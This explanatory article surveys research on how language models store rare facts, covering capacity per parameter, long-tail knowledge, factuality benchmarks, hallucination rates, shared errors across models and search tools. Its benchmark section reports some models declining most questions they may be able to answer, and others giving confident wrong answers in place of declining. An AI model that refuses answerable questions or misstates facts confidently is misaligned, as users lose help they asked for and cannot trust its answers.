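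Other things besides frequency probably affect the order in which a model learns. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the time a skill takes to learn is inversely proportional to its frequency only under the simplest training method, and compares the theory with a "domino" model. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A model may therefore learn a rare skill fairly early if that skill consists mostly of common ones. This usually doesn't apply to rare facts, because a fact such as the year a sports club was founded doesn't follow from anything else the model has learned.

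### How many facts fit in a model

Facts that a model cannot infer take up space in its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much space by training models on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random, which gives about 48 bits of information per person, excluding the name.

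When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, a model stored about 2 bits per parameter (one of the model's weights). When each fact appeared 100 times, it stored about 1 bit. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold about 4 million of these biographies at 1,000 appearances per fact and about 2 million at 100. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

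Models trained on ordinary text have much less room for useful facts because other text competes for it. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, they stored only 1.3 times less.

Labeling the useful text with its source reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The models learned to prioritize that source although nothing identified it as useful. This is closer to allocating attention than to absorbing whatever appears most often, but the models still prioritized what helped them predict text.

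A model can store more facts without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each answer. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one that used 8.8% of its parameters per token, yet its storage capacity was only 1.3 times smaller than they would expect from an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters.

### Rare facts and larger models

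Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to connect a model's knowledge to its training text. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. The questions with few matching documents were not harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest ones.

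Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents and estimated that it would match human accuracy only at more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times the size of the largest BLOOM. This was a long extrapolation from models that had mostly read their training text only once, so it is weak evidence of what other kinds of training could achieve.

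They also doubted that more varied text would help. Across five datasets collected by different groups, the rank correlations between the document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so facts that were rare in one dataset were usually rare in the others.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 newer models on about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of increasing rarity. For the 93 open models whose size is public, size alone explained 91% of the variation in accuracy, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. The gain was 7 points in the easiest tier, where small models already answered most questions correctly. It rose to 30 points in the fourth tier and fell to 2 in the rarest.

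The most capable models now answer more questions about rare facts correctly. GPT-5 answered 44% of the sixth tier correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 67%. In the rarest tier, the best models answer only 22% to 28% correctly, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses.

Better training methods have improved reasoning much more than factual knowledge. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models of a given size gained 0.13 percentage points a month on Li's questions (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). On GPQA Diamond, the science test with some of the fastest price falls, the gain was about 2 points a month. The price of reaching a fixed score on a reasoning test is therefore a poor guide to the price of storing more facts.

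Li's method partly guarantees that larger models do better. Li used six reference models of increasing capability to set the tiers, and discarded questions that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. This removed about 15% of the candidate questions. Li regards them as ambiguous, but some may have concerned facts that the stronger model didn't know. Although the results are good evidence that larger models know more overall, they don't reliably show whether those models also lose facts that smaller ones had.

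### Which facts stay missing

The remaining gaps depend on how often people write a fact down. Li asked models to identify 345 computer scientists and name something connected with their work. On average, the models recognized 7% of scientists with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with more than 10,000.

Fame within a field explained only part of the difference. Researchers in programming languages had a recognition rate of 44%, compared with 18% for those in computer architecture, who had slightly more citations on average. Li suggests that tutorials, blog posts and course materials explain this gap. At similar citation counts, the rate was also higher for researchers with distinctive names (45%) than for those with common East Asian names (23%).

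Language models know some details poorly even for famous subjects. For well-known institutions and places, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of documents may mention a bridge without giving the year it opened. As a model grows, it starts learning about new subjects while it still lacks details about earlier ones.

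In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that models still fail on rare, specialized, cultural and time-dependent knowledge, although average performance has improved. If models struggle to learn facts that appear rarely in their training data, they should also struggle with facts recorded mainly in a less-used language. Kandpal and colleagues did not test this. They counted only English documents and did not examine whether a model can answer in English using something it read in another language.

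### Accuracy and wrong answers

When a language model lacks a fact, it can decline to answer or give a wrong answer. A wrong answer usually does more harm, but many benchmarks reported only the share of correct answers, which made the two outcomes look the same.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions on which GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50%. The set covered some narrow topics unusually heavily, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, errors and some of the easiest questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on the smaller set rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

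When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. Higher scores therefore show that newer models lack many of the gaps in knowledge that older ones had, but not how many gaps remain overall. The newest models would again score low on a set of questions chosen because they fail them.

A model can also score low because it declines questions it may be able to answer. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models it wanted their best guess, and the average share of questions they declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Li attributes the drop in Claude Opus's score, from 73.5% with version 4.6 to 61.9% with version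 4.8, mostly to more frequent refusals.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), contains 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models work without tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly.

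The best accuracy was 39% in November 2025 and rose quickly. Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.5 at 57% in April 2026, and its *AA-Omniscience* page had Claude Fable 5.1 at 67% by September. Size may explain part of the progress. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that size helped Grok 4, an early leader, which has 3 trillion parameters according to Elon Musk.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its scores are not directly comparable with those from the earlier version. Some figures in the table were calculated from the published scores and are approximate.

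| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | Original, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5, high effort | Original, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original, 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
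| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 did, mainly because it answers more questions correctly. When it fails to answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer almost three-quarters of the time instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers. A user who loses a lot from each false statement would be better off with Carbon.

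A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge either. In September 2026, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%. Such a small model cannot know many of the answers, so it must have declined most of the questions or given partial answers.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

If different models made the same mistakes, asking a second one would not reveal them. Li took pairs of models and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer to rare-fact questions that both had failed. For pairs from different companies with at least ten shared failures, the median rate was 0% and the average was 2%. For versions that shared their weights, the rate was usually between 30% and 55%.

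Among the pairs that stood out, GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 38% of the 21 questions they both got wrong. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, shared many errors with several other companies' models, and Li suspects that its developers trained it on other models' output. Agreement would also be more common on questions with only a few possible answers. Two models guessing at random will agree half the time on a yes-or-no question but will rarely pick the same founding year.

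Models can give different wrong answers and still lack the same facts. Li used only Qwen models to set the first four tiers, but other companies' models also did worse as the facts got rarer. Kandpal and colleagues found similar document counts in different datasets, which would explain this. The missing facts do not overlap completely, since Jackson and colleagues found that models from three laboratories led in different fields. A second model is therefore more useful for detecting a false statement than for supplying the missing fact.

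Mistakes also change from one generation to the next. When consecutive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer less than 10% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both wrong in 15 cases and never gave the same wrong answer. These counts are small, but they suggest that a new model can lack the same fact as the old one and give a different wrong answer. A list of an old model's false statements would then be of little use for predicting its successor's.

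### Looking facts up

A model with a search tool can use facts that are not stored in its weights. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy improved most on the rarest facts. A simple search program that matched words also helped, but it was somewhat worse at finding passages about rare facts, so it only narrowed the gap in accuracy between common and rare facts.

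A language model's accuracy can improve faster when it can search than when it relies on memory. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of questions that allowed searching, and 35% fewer on another set that had to be answered from memory.

Search also makes it reasonable to build a small model that reasons well but stores little knowledge, like Karpathy's "cognitive core". Some models are already partly like this. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's index of general intelligence, but its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was close to that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, and its hallucination rate was higher. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and larger model with weaker general abilities, had one of the better overall scores on AA-Omniscience.

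A model's accuracy also depends on whether it searches when it needs to. Suppose Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 each search only when they would otherwise not give a definite answer, and 90% of searches succeed. Without searching, Haiku answers 16% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly. It would search on about 62% of the questions and get about 72% right overall. GPT-5 answers 39% correctly without searching, but it would search on only about 12% and get about 49% right overall. Searching on every question would remove GPT-5's disadvantage, but both models would run many searches for answers they could already give correctly.

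Stored knowledge remains useful even to a model that searches well. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model may need to understand an acronym or some background before it can write a good query, and that a model that knows more can skip slow and costly searches. Finding a fact is also different from reasoning with it. Earlier research on rare knowledge had concentrated on whether models could recall facts, so *CoLoTa* (2025) offers a dataset for testing commonsense reasoning about obscure people and things.

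### Facts missing from the training text

Models fail to learn many facts that their training text probably contained. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 answered 55.7% of them correctly and declined to answer 13%, so it got about 31% wrong. A larger model, or one trained on text that repeated these facts more often, could close such gaps.

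The training text may also contain nothing about a subject. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a full dataset and once after deleting the documents relevant to a sample of quiz questions. The sample had 100 questions from each of several groups, sorted by how many relevant documents the full dataset contained. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Where there had been few, both models did badly and the deletion made little difference. This experiment gives better evidence than a correlation would that a model can recall a fact because it appeared often in the training text.

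The deletion was crude: it removed about 30% of the dataset, and when the researchers checked a sample of the documents their method picked out, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. They also kept the model the same size and gave it no search tool, so the experiment does not show how much could be recovered with later computation.

Whether a language model can work out a fact it hasn't stored probably depends on whether the fact follows from what it has stored. A model that has learned arithmetic can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. But general knowledge may only narrow a university's founding year down to about 500 possibilities, and choosing among them takes about nine more bits of information, which no amount of reasoning will supply.

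Li's comparison of 30 models with and without extended reasoning fits this account. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average. It helped most with moderately rare facts and made no difference for the rarest tier. Li concludes that reasoning helps models retrieve stored facts but does not create new ones.

A model can learn a new fact of this kind only from a document, so if nobody has written one, somebody has to collect the facts.
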